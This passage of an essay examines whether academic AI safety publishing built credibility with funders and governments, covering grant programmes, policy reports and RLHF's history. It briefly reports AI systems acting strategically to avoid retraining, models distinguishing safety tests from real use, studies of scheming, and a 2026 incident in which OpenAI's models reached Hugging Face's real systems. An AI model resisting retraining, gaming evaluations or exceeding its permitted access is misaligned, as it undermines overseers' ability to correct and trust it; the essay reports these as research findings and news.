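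Open Philanthropy could observe the reviews but not vote, and its employees could not take part in proposals. NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, most of them about robots, self-driving cars, power systems or other machines that act in unpredictable surroundings. A Harvard project aims to provide theoretical guarantees that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, will not stray from its intended behaviour, in the "near and long term". None of NSF's summaries mentions extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

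The call excluded proposals that would improve safety only as a by-product of better ordinary performance, which should have kept out some of the relabelled work that worried Open Philanthropy. But an excellent proposal, made in good faith, could still be entirely about self-driving cars. Someone worried about catastrophe might value such research for its methods, as Hendrycks did, or feel that the money had gone to a different problem. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

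### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, set up the Alignment Project, a fund closer to the original worry. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported its start in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that by February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute had attracted almost 300 applicants in 2015.

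The institute chose 60 projects. One comes from LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build an AI system that judges hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI. As expected, well-known professors from other disciplines were now willing to put their names to alignment research.

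The institute justified the fund by pointing to the growing capability of AI, since methods that work on today's models may fail on more autonomous ones. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* adds a political motive, encouraging public confidence while AI changes public services. Neither announcement cites an incident or a body of published papers.

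Published research could still have mattered through the people involved. The UK AI Security Institute says in *The Alignment Project* that it has hired over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some of them had presumably learned about alignment from the earlier literature. The institute also defines alignment partly as avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight, and *Concrete Problems* lists both problems.

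Public money covers only part of the fund. Its backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, several charities, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. It said that no single organization could make artificial general intelligence safe and that it wanted to support ideas people could pursue outside the big laboratories. A company developing the technology has its own reasons to fund such work and does not need papers to be accepted at conferences to believe that the problem exists.

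In February 2026 the institute expected to take applications for a second round that summer. According to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though the institute plans other academic grants.

### Who pays in 2026

The White House called for funding like Britain's a week before the Alignment Project began, and in 2026 DARPA and NSF were preparing a programme for universities called AI Forge. Granted AI, a company that writes about grants for prospective applicants, reported that the agencies expected to make several awards a year of about $750,000 to $3 million each. The agencies asked universities about their national security partnerships, so defence is probably part of the motive. Replies were due by 22 June, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident cannot have prompted AI Forge or the earlier British and NSF programmes.

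Some foundations without roots in the early AI safety community have also funded safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a fund for this work. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a very mainstream American foundation, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation among the fund's supporters. But the other backers are four AI companies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute. The forum is now spending the fund's remaining money on a few narrow projects.

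Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy, has its own AI safety programme. It supports Bengio as well as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. A funder can evidently take safety seriously without requiring its grantees to agree about catastrophe. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues for funding academics because leading companies, which do most of the safety research on the largest models, have less commercial incentive to study basic questions whose answers would benefit everyone.

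Open Philanthropy did more than any other funder to build the field. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen wrote for the funder that, since its first grants, AI had advanced rapidly, more experts agreed about the worst risks, and researchers had begun to find evidence of them. In some experiments, AI systems had behaved strategically to avoid retraining. Berger and Oehlsen cite published research for what it found about the danger and do not credit the prestige of the conferences where it appeared.

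They also wrote that many promising projects remained underfunded. They had an interest in saying so, because they hoped to attract other donors, but the size of the public programmes supports their claim. Open Philanthropy had recently offered $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. This was twice the planned budget of the NSF programme, a quarter of which Open Philanthropy had contributed, and more than the whole Alignment Project, which was worth about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate. If Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, lost interest in the subject, academic safety researchers could lose more funding than they did when either government programme closed to applications.

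## Gaining the trust of policymakers

A government can fund research on a danger without deciding that the danger is real. Restricting what companies may build is a much bigger step, and the officials responsible usually can't judge the technical claims. If one researcher tells a civil servant that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and another says the experiment was badly designed, the civil servant has no good way to tell who is right.

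Officials rely on other people's judgement. They ask what most experts believe, take advice from people in the field, and look for sources to cite when a company's lawyers ask why the government needs a new rule. Published research might help with each of these by shifting expert opinion over time, giving safety researchers the track record they need to become advisers, and providing sources to cite.

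Proponents of the credibility argument disagreed about what officials should do once they were listening. In 2016, Karnofsky feared that premature regulation might slow down useful AI or drive research underground or abroad. He even worried that the people he might fund to study misuse would have a reason to draw as much attention to the subject as possible.

### The White House report of October 2016

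An early test came in October 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report set out the White House's view of AI, after a series of public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses.

The council's technology committee described a scenario in which AI systems design ever better AI systems until people lose control, but judged that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, the committee said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

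That argument is sensible if there is plenty of time. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of "the private-sector expert community" that AI as capable as a person was at least decades away. In a footnote, it acknowledged that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead. The council also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040. That was only 24 years away, so the experts agreed less than the committee suggested.

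In a journal article, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues reviewed 95 predictions about AI and found that most of the forecasters expected human-level AI within 20 years of their predictions. The council cited this as a sign of how hard such forecasting is. A peer-reviewed paper by people worried about catastrophe thus gave officials a reason to distrust forecasts, including alarming ones.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much better. The council noted that several workshop speakers had referred to it and that its first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the workshop on safety and control. The council also reprinted the paper's whole list of five problems, even though the preprint was less than four months old and no conference had accepted it. But it presented them as practical difficulties in building a good cleaning robot, and summed them up as the problem of giving machines common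 sense. It did not connect them to the superintelligence scenario it had described 25 pages earlier.

The responses to the request for comments help to explain this. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects excerpts from some of them, with a warning that the cuts remove important nuance. Stephen Smith, writing for the AI society AAAI, called for urgent safety research and a new discipline of AI safety engineering, with funding. He also wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had presented it. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Google's research company X agreed that *Concrete Problems* had picked the right technical challenges.

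An official could accept all of these responses at once by supporting safety engineering and ignoring superintelligence, and the council did roughly that. Within months, the topic of safety had gained standing in Washington, but the claim of catastrophic risk had gained very little. For that claim to gain more, papers would first have had to change what AAAI told the government, which is unfair to expect of a literature that had barely begun. The episode is therefore better evidence of how officials use expert opinion than of how papers can eventually change it.

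The outcome was close to a success by Karnofsky's standard. The council wanted to adapt existing rules for products such as cars and drones, and it recommended that officials watch for milestones in AI and report them to senior leaders. MIRI also found the result "very promising". People who thought governments should already be preparing for a catastrophe had less reason to be pleased.

President Obama went slightly further than the council in an interview with *Wired* that month, which MIRI quoted in part. He saw some prudence in choosing benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. He said he had spoken to people like Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligent machines, and he cited no research.

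### Critch's argument about feasible demands

In one of the 2016 responses to the White House, Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, wrote that machine learning researchers needed more of computer security experts' habit of suspicion. Four years later, he argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that technical research could help governments demand more from AI companies.

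Critch called social and political pressure on the effects of AI a "governance demand". People might demand, for example, that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. He thought researchers should anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions early. Lawmakers and professional bodies rarely require something that looks technically impossible, so a published method can make a demand legitimate, meaning that everyone can see it might reasonably become a standard. A company that then meets the demand strengthens it further, because its competitors can no longer claim that meeting it is impossible.

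Interpretability research shows how technical progress might strengthen the case for regulation. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council observed that it was typically impossible to get a straightforward explanation of why a trained model worked. If a legislator had demanded such explanations that year, companies would have objected, with some justification, that compliance was impossible. That objection is much weaker if researchers are one year away from a method than if they are ten years away. Once the method exists, companies have to explain why they aren't using it.

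Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for its helpfulness in preventing an existential catastrophe, tied for the highest score among his ten research areas, though he called all the scores entirely subjective. He thought its most important use might be between institutions. Two countries that can inspect each other's AI systems have a better chance of agreeing on a treaty about them.

This argument doesn't depend on the transfer assumption. An interpretability paper can convince a legislator that a rule is feasible without convincing anyone that AI is dangerous. The legislator still needs another reason to want the rule, and the argument works only for demands that a technique can meet. It is little help to someone who wants companies to stop training more powerful systems, since stopping does not require a new algorithm.

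The aim of gaining policymakers' trust also favours different papers. Critch gave only 1 out of 10 each to preference learning, the subject of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and to robustness in unfamiliar conditions. Someone who only wanted safety papers at NeurIPS would have counted both subjects as successes, but Critch thought companies would pay for them anyway because they need products that work. He added that progress in alignment could even do harm by bringing powerful systems into use sooner and leaving less time to negotiate treaties.

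A commenter objected that most governance demands will be vague, like a demand for fairness, and that engineers will have to teach systems what people mean by them. If a law forbade chatbots to pass themselves off as human, for example, developers could train a model on people's judgements about which replies are deceptive, then make sure that the training holds up in new situations. Critch scored these two areas of research lowest, reasoning that companies had enough incentive to develop the methods without help from people worried about extinction. The objection seems right about how companies would comply with such a law, but it doesn't quite answer that reasoning.

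Critch insisted that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even when doing so would make a demand look more legitimate. A legislature that believes an overstated paper may require a test that doesn't work, and a company could then obey the law while its systems remained dangerous.

### Safety researchers in government

Safety research most clearly benefited its proponents in government by helping them get jobs there. In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, and introduced him as a pioneer of learning from human feedback. Britain's AI Safety Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who with Christiano and Amodei had written the original proposal for supervising AI through debate.

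In both cases, technical work gave officials a reason to trust a person, who could then advise them on risks that the work hardly mentioned. The credibility argument predicted this effect, but conferences were only partly responsible for it. The debate proposal was a preprint, and both men had worked at OpenAI, which probably impressed officials at least as much as a NIPS paper did.

Once a government has its own researchers, it depends less on other people's publications. The British body, now called the UK AI Security Institute, tests models itself, in some cases before their release and by agreement with the companies that make them. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published their joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI as their own technical reports, without waiting for a conference to review them. This is clearly better for an official who wants to know about a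 particular model, because the company may have replaced it by the time a conference accepts a paper. Published research still matters to these tests because many of the methods come from it and many of the testers trained by doing it.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Their joint declaration warned of possible "catastrophic" harm, a very different position from the White House's in 2016. By the time of the meeting, ChatGPT had been out for about a year, and Bengio and Hinton had publicly changed their minds about AI's risks.

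The countries at Bletchley also asked for a regular scientific assessment and had Bengio lead it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the latest assessment. The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the text. The report was published on 3 February and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a summary by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

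Those references include preprints and company reports as evidence alongside conference papers, so work can be cited without being accepted at a conference. The interim edition of May 2024 explained that not all its sources had been peer reviewed because the field moves so fast. It relied on other signs of quality, such as a clear account of the methods and an honest discussion of objections. The edition of January 2025 marked work from AI companies with an asterisk so that readers could take the companies' interests into account.

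This counts against premise 3, that standing comes mainly from ML researchers' own peer review. A minister who relies on the assessment does not need to know where any of its 1,451 sources were published, because the experts have already judged them. Bengio's reputation makes the assessment easier to trust, and he earned that reputation with decades of peer-reviewed papers, most of them not about safety.

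BISI noted, among other findings, that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, and that models had learned to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. The last finding matters most for the old argument about catastrophe, because recognizing tests is one of the abilities a system would need in the scenario Ngo and colleagues described.

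The experts made no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. In 2016, Karnofsky had hoped for credible public analysis that might argue for or against intervention, and governments themselves later commissioned something close to it.

In a press release carried by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed a "strong scientific evidence-base to take the right decisions". Ministers can be expected to praise the reports they launch, so the order of events is more informative than the quote. Governments first decided that they had a problem and then asked for the evidence.

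### What prompted governments to act in 2025 and 2026

Governments did not become more active on AI safety as published research accumulated, which counts against the idea that such research drives official action. In 2025 the three big ML conferences accepted more safety papers than in the previous six years combined. That January, on his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In June his administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and announced that the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyber-attacks and crime.

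These changes happened because a new American president had different views and the British government wanted to be seen as friendly to AI while still taking security seriously. Nothing in the research explains them. Papers might have limited the damage, but national security is a simpler explanation for why both institutes survived under their new names.

Research had more influence in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead. Their report, published in June 2025, drew on research about AI and on the history of industries such as tobacco. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes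 an old worry about AI accidents, that a model will escape its developer's control.

Newsom had already said he wanted some kind of law when the academics began their report, so it did not start the process. It probably shaped the result, and it gave him something respectable to cite. SB 53 also fits Critch's account rather well, except that company practice had shown the law's main requirement was feasible more directly than any conference paper. Legislators could see that leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

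When the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, officials could see why it was a problem without a reviewer's opinion. OpenAI admitted that its models had reached a real company's systems. Common Dreams later reported that 68% of American voters backed a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar for a pause in AI. That support surely comes more from frightening news and insiders' warnings than from papers that hardly any voter has read.

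Papers could still affect what a government does after such an incident. Ten years earlier, *Concrete Problems* had listed the problem of keeping a system from doing serious harm while it explores, and people have studied it ever since. An official who wants to know how models in a test could reach a real company, and what might prevent it next time, can consult that work. Without it, the official might have felt as much pressure to act but had fewer sensible options.

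### The case for plain warnings

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks technical respectability is the wrong thing to offer officials. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), he argues that people who work on AI policy should say openly that they think AI could kill everyone. He recalls urging the other guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

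Soares thinks mild proposals can arouse suspicion. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be far more explicit about extinction. By his account, the bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, and politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about regulation as a gift to China or to the big technology companies. He argues that people who really believed everyone might die would not ask for annual reports. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both theories.

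Three months after Soares's essay, Newsom signed SB 53, which was weaker than SB 1047. That seems to support the friend's view. Soares could answer that publishing a safety framework won't stop a superintelligent system, in which case we can learn little from the law's success about how to pass the measures he wants. They disagree partly about tactics and partly about how much a modest law is worth.

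His main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before it came out, they asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive for a book with that title, but the sample is small, and Soares was promoting the book when he reported it. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some praised the book privately, but no member of Congress who did so had been willing to endorse it publicly. Soares's friend found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

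Vance is a better example of an official who engaged with the danger without help from a conference. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published online, in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. Asked soon afterwards whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* presents this as a good sign because Vance was discussing the real problem. Some of Soares's friends thought it was a bad sign because he seemed determined to keep racing.

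Even Soares relies on scientific standing when somebody dismisses the danger. He suggests asking what that person knows that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. The question would have persuaded few people in 2016, when AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical. It works now because people like Hinton and Bengio say openly that they are afraid, and they became famous for work on neural networks rather than papers about safety.

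## Assumptions about time, academic incentives and side effects

Premise 6 of the credibility argument is that the gain from publishing comes in time to matter and outweighs the downsides. It would fail if academic reputations took too long to build, if conferences drew researchers away from the most important problems, or if safety papers sped up the technology their authors feared. Hinton and Bengio, for example, spent decades earning the reputations that make officials listen to them now, and people who thought in 2016 that advanced AI might arrive within twenty years couldn't count on having that long.

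### How long an academic career takes

In 2017 Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He named a year because Open Philanthropy had said "20 years" in 2016, and he didn't want it to keep saying "20 years" every year.

A student who reads *Concrete Problems* in 2016 might start a PhD on reward hacking in 2018, finish in 2023, become a professor in 2025 and see their first students graduate in about 2030. If one of those graduates becomes a professor two years later, that person's first students would graduate in 2037, just after the date Dewey had in mind.

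Suppose ten PhD students start in 2018 and, to be generous, three of them become professors in 2025. Each professor takes on two students a year, who all finish in five years. The professors will have produced no graduates by the end of 2028, 6 by the end of 2030, 24 by the end of 2033 and 42 by the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrived in 2036, these graduates would outnumber the original ten by about four to one, but if it arrived in 2028, only the original ten would have PhDs.

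Dewey recommended training PhD students even if timelines were short, because they could start on the problems at once. In the example, this is true of the first ten students, who could study reward hacking from 2018, but much less so of the other 42. Students also contribute before they graduate. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, results worth publishing can take a whole six-year PhD in biology or astrophysics, but experiments in AI are much quicker.

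Paul Christiano's career shows how fast this can work. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group, University of California* (2015) summarizes an interview with him from the year he first wrote about learning from human feedback. Two years later he was first author of the NIPS paper on human preferences. But he was exceptional, and was thinking about alignment before any conference paper could have drawn him to it.

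Dewey also said that Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference if transformative AI came within about twenty years, and that a major test for its projects was whether they would be useful in that case. Paying students directly clearly would be, while waiting for professors to train more professors would help only if transformative AI arrived near the end of that period.

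As of late 2026, AI has not changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but a 10% chance that it will by 2036 no longer seems bold. Less than ten years ago, a handful of GPUs, the chips that run AI, were enough to train a language model. Transformer reports that a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000. The Hugging Face break-in and Christiano's own warning about loss of control came in 2026.

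AI safety research was also slow to gain academic respectability. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". If academics changed their minds only when AI itself had become impressive, the papers of 2016–2020 either took longer to persuade them than proponents had hoped or played a smaller part in persuading them.

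If transformative AI arrives before 2030, most of the expected benefit of gaining credibility with new professors will be lost. The remaining benefits will be the students who started early and whatever standing the subject has already gained. Someone starting in 2026 would have more reason to spend a few months in a training programme such as MATS than five years on a PhD, if they could get in. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that it is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, an online post, adds that growing academic interest makes a PhD more valuable by making an academic career in alignment easier, but less valuable because each new student is less needed in academic-style safety research.

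### Whether future AI would resemble the AI of 2016

The plan also assumed that experience with the machine learning of the time would be useful for much more advanced systems. If human-level AI had needed different algorithms, as Andrew Ng expected in 2015, students who had spent five years on neural networks might have had to start again. Even the speaker in the 2016 talk behind MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, which relied on this assumption, only called it "plausible" that future AGI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the day.

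The assumption has held up well. Today's chatbots are neural networks, and companies train them partly with the method that Christiano and his colleagues published in 2017. Many of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) expected the first human-level AI to be a relative of GPT-4, probably bigger, with some new tweaks and extra software that lets it act on its own. A few thought it would require larger breakthroughs.

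Some of the individual problems from 2016 are more relevant now than others. The imaginary cleaning robot learned only from its reward, so it had no information that people mind when vases get broken. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about vases before anyone trains it to do a job. It probably has that information, and the harder question is whether it will act on it. Scalable oversight has become more pressing, because people now use AI for work they can't easily check.

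Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for the 2017 method and its descendants. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) criticised much early alignment work for dealing with parts of the problem that RLHF solves while missing the important ways in which RLHF fails. He thought much of this work would have been necessary only if learning from people had required an impractical number of human judgements. He gave no examples, so it is hard to check how much of the literature he had in mind.

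Even researchers who guessed the right kind of system could be too early. Christiano had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in scale. He considered this the most convincing argument against the value of his early work. Most follow-ups to RLHF worked poorly until models improved, so researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the intervening years on something that worked on smaller models.

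If AI had taken a completely different path, safety might still have kept some respectability as a subject, because professors who already took it seriously would have had no reason to stop. But the students would have lost their head start, and premise 4 would have been true only of research that no longer mattered.

### What conferences reward

Conference reviewers favour new ideas and measurable improvements on systems that people can test today, so some problems are much better for a career than others. A doctoral student can show that a new training method raises a classifier's accuracy on distorted images from 71% to 76% (invented figures). If nobody has built a system that behaves well only while people can still switch it off, it is far harder to show progress on preventing that behaviour. A student who needs several papers to graduate therefore has good reason to work on the classifier.

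Gavin Leech and his co-authors described 43 bad research habits that fall short of fraud in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024). They blamed the strong incentive to report the best result so far on some measure. Safety researchers who judge their work by the same measures will probably pick up some of these habits, and an exaggerated result about safety could do more harm than one about translation.

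But some of the pressure is healthy. *The role of academia in AI safety*, an essay for people worried about catastrophe, argues that writing papers forces researchers to be concrete and gives them the tight feedback they need. It suggests that vagueness may keep some extraordinary researchers away from a problem they already think is important. The cleaning robot supports this point, because several of the old worries became much easier to work on once somebody had to describe an experiment.

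Funders tried to counteract the conferences' preferences. In 2017 Dewey said that it had been easier than expected to find projects that suited both AI researchers and Open Philanthropy. But the problems Open Philanthropy cared about most were a little unusual and hard to communicate, so its staff spent a lot of time talking with professors and students before choosing projects. In his call for proposals, *AI alignment topics*, Christiano went further and asked for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. He expected the money to go to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or to people with unusual backgrounds, though he wouldn't turn down a project for being too traditional.

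This sort of funding limits the damage but needs a funder who understands the problem and has time for long conversations. The credibility argument was attractive partly because a field with its own prestige would run without such a funder. If conference incentives favour easy measurements strongly enough, the field will grow but researchers will spend their time on work that does little about catastrophe, and premise 6 will fail.

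### Leech's estimate of what academia contributes

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued that people worried about catastrophe were underrating academics who had never heard of their concerns. He set out to find a lower bound for the academics' contribution in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and then asked what share of their work was relevant to controlling AGI. His formula was

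*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

where *SR* is the relevant share, *C* is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable and *S* is the share on short-term safety. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and *SL* is the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. Robustness is an example of the overlap, because a system that breaks when it meets a little noise is both unsafe and a bad product.

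Leech then counted academic work in neighbouring areas as 80% less effective than work aimed explicitly at AGI. He left out industry and every academic subject except technical AI. He also ignored academia's advantages, such as senior supervisors, access to government money and influence on students and policy.

Invented shares show how the formula works. Suppose that 80% of AI work is on capabilities and 2% on short-term safety, and that both overlaps are 5%. Then

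*SR* = (0.80 × 0.05 × 0.05) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.003.

That is 0.3% of the field, or 252 of 84,000 academics. After the discount, they do as much work as about 50 people working directly on the problem. By comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, since late 2018, and he knew of 37 among them who worked on alignment full time.

Leech concluded that academia contributed at least on the same order as people who worked explicitly on alignment. He was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in his particular numbers, and he warned readers not to trust the model's averages. The weak point is *SL*, the share of short-term safety work that helps in the long term, because it multiplies both terms. If *SL* is only 0.5%, the 50 people in the example become 5.

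His critics focused on this overlap. One commenter gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. The commenter guessed that people aiming at alignment did about 70% of the work, weighted by its value. In the example above, if 50 such people did 70% of the work and the 252 academics did the rest, each academic would contribute about 9% as much as one of the 50, so the discount would be about 91% instead of 80%.

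Leech had checked his model by listing mainstream ideas that matter for alignment. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want from how they behave. The commenter counted nine such ideas over two decades, and noted that Leech thought two ideas from alignment researchers in 2019 alone were more significant. Leech replied that he had not searched systematically and had listed only the ideas he happened to come across. This is a fair defence of the list, but it means the examples give his estimate little support.

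Another commenter pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare a crowded cause just because many academics study animals. That seems right about current effort, but Leech also predicted that ordinary academic incentives would bring in more and more safety researchers, who could eventually far outnumber the people who started the field. Hundreds of recent conference papers by authors with no visible link to the early safety community support his prediction so far, although most full-time safety researchers work outside universities.

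Leech's estimate partly supports the credibility argument and partly undermines it. If he is right, new researchers are useful even if they never think about extinction, which is what Hendrycks hoped. But many of the academics he counted were doing this work for their own reasons. Stanford's Center for AI Safety studied many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment, so nobody had to make concern about catastrophe respectable first. If his critics are right, the researchers attracted by prestige are useful only if they come to aim at the problem itself, and the argument relies more heavily on premise 5, the weakest of the six.

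### Leaving peer review behind

Many researchers who expect AGI soon have stopped trying to please conference reviewers. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, asked several of them why. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, head of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect AGI within two years might feel they have no time for writing.

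These researchers have a point, because they can get detailed criticism from knowledgeable readers much sooner on LessWrong. For someone who expects AGI in two years, a three-month wait for a decision takes up an eighth of the remaining time, though authors can usually do other work while they wait. Writing the paper often takes more time away from other research than the wait does.

But the people who give that criticism on LessWrong are often friends of the author and share the same assumptions. Transformer describes a small community in which researchers, their funders and employees of AI companies live and work close together, mostly around London and San Francisco. They risk mistaking agreement among themselves for evidence. Researchers cited in the article compare studies of AI scheming to the ape language research of fifty years ago, when people who badly wanted to find language in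 apes read too much into what they saw. These critics take the risk of scheming seriously, which is why they want more rigorous experiments.

Avoiding mainstream conferences can also lead to duplicated work. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings) ignore the mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, fashions within a small community can also misdirect researchers, so avoiding conferences doesn't free them from bad incentives.

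Transformer also argues that researchers who leave academia give up some of the public trust it has inherited. It cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. A conference acceptance probably doesn't earn any of that trust, since few members of the public have heard of ICML. The loss of trust probably matters more among other scientists, who know what acceptance means.

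Conferences are also not the only source of authority. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter. Preprints can therefore bring an author attention without peer review. Companies can test models that nobody else is allowed to examine, so a company report about a new model may be the only evidence there is. The governments' scientific assessment that Bengio leads relies on such reports.

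Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and posts for unflattering implications, and said most of the staff's comments were about appearances rather than rigour. In another account, a former researcher there said claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. One or two unhappy former employees could be mistaken or unfair, but the incentive they describe is obvious.

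The more standing people can earn from preprints and company reports, the weaker premise 3 becomes. Conference acceptance still has one advantage over a company report, because readers can't dismiss an independent reviewer's approval as public relations.

### Training from human feedback

Safety research can also help companies build more powerful AI, and publishing it spreads that help. Proponents of field-building knew this early on. Christiano told Open Philanthropy in a 2015 interview that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. He also saw possible benefits, such as using AI to deal with other threats to humanity's survival, and was highly uncertain about the overall effect. He thought a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its money sped up AI, because it might push the field towards safety.

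RLHF became the main test of that judgement because it went into ChatGPT. Christiano explained in 2023 that before 2017 most of the ML researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper difficulties, such as a system that learns to do things that look good to its supervisors but aren't. He thought most audiences wouldn't be convinced that RLHF couldn't fix some speculative problem when nobody had built RLHF or observed the problem, so he wanted to make the basic method work first.

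This resembles the credibility argument, with a working system in place of prestige. Christiano considered using artificial feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano and a colleague tried the method on a language model in 2017, but the results did not look promising enough to scale it up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed its first language-model project in 2019. By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, colleagues had begun applying the results to products.

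Christiano thought that safety researchers had overestimated the harm. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He estimated that this work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

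He also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the change would have been more sudden when they found out. He expected most effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, where researchers could observe real deception instead of imagining it. RLHF would help them build realistic examples.

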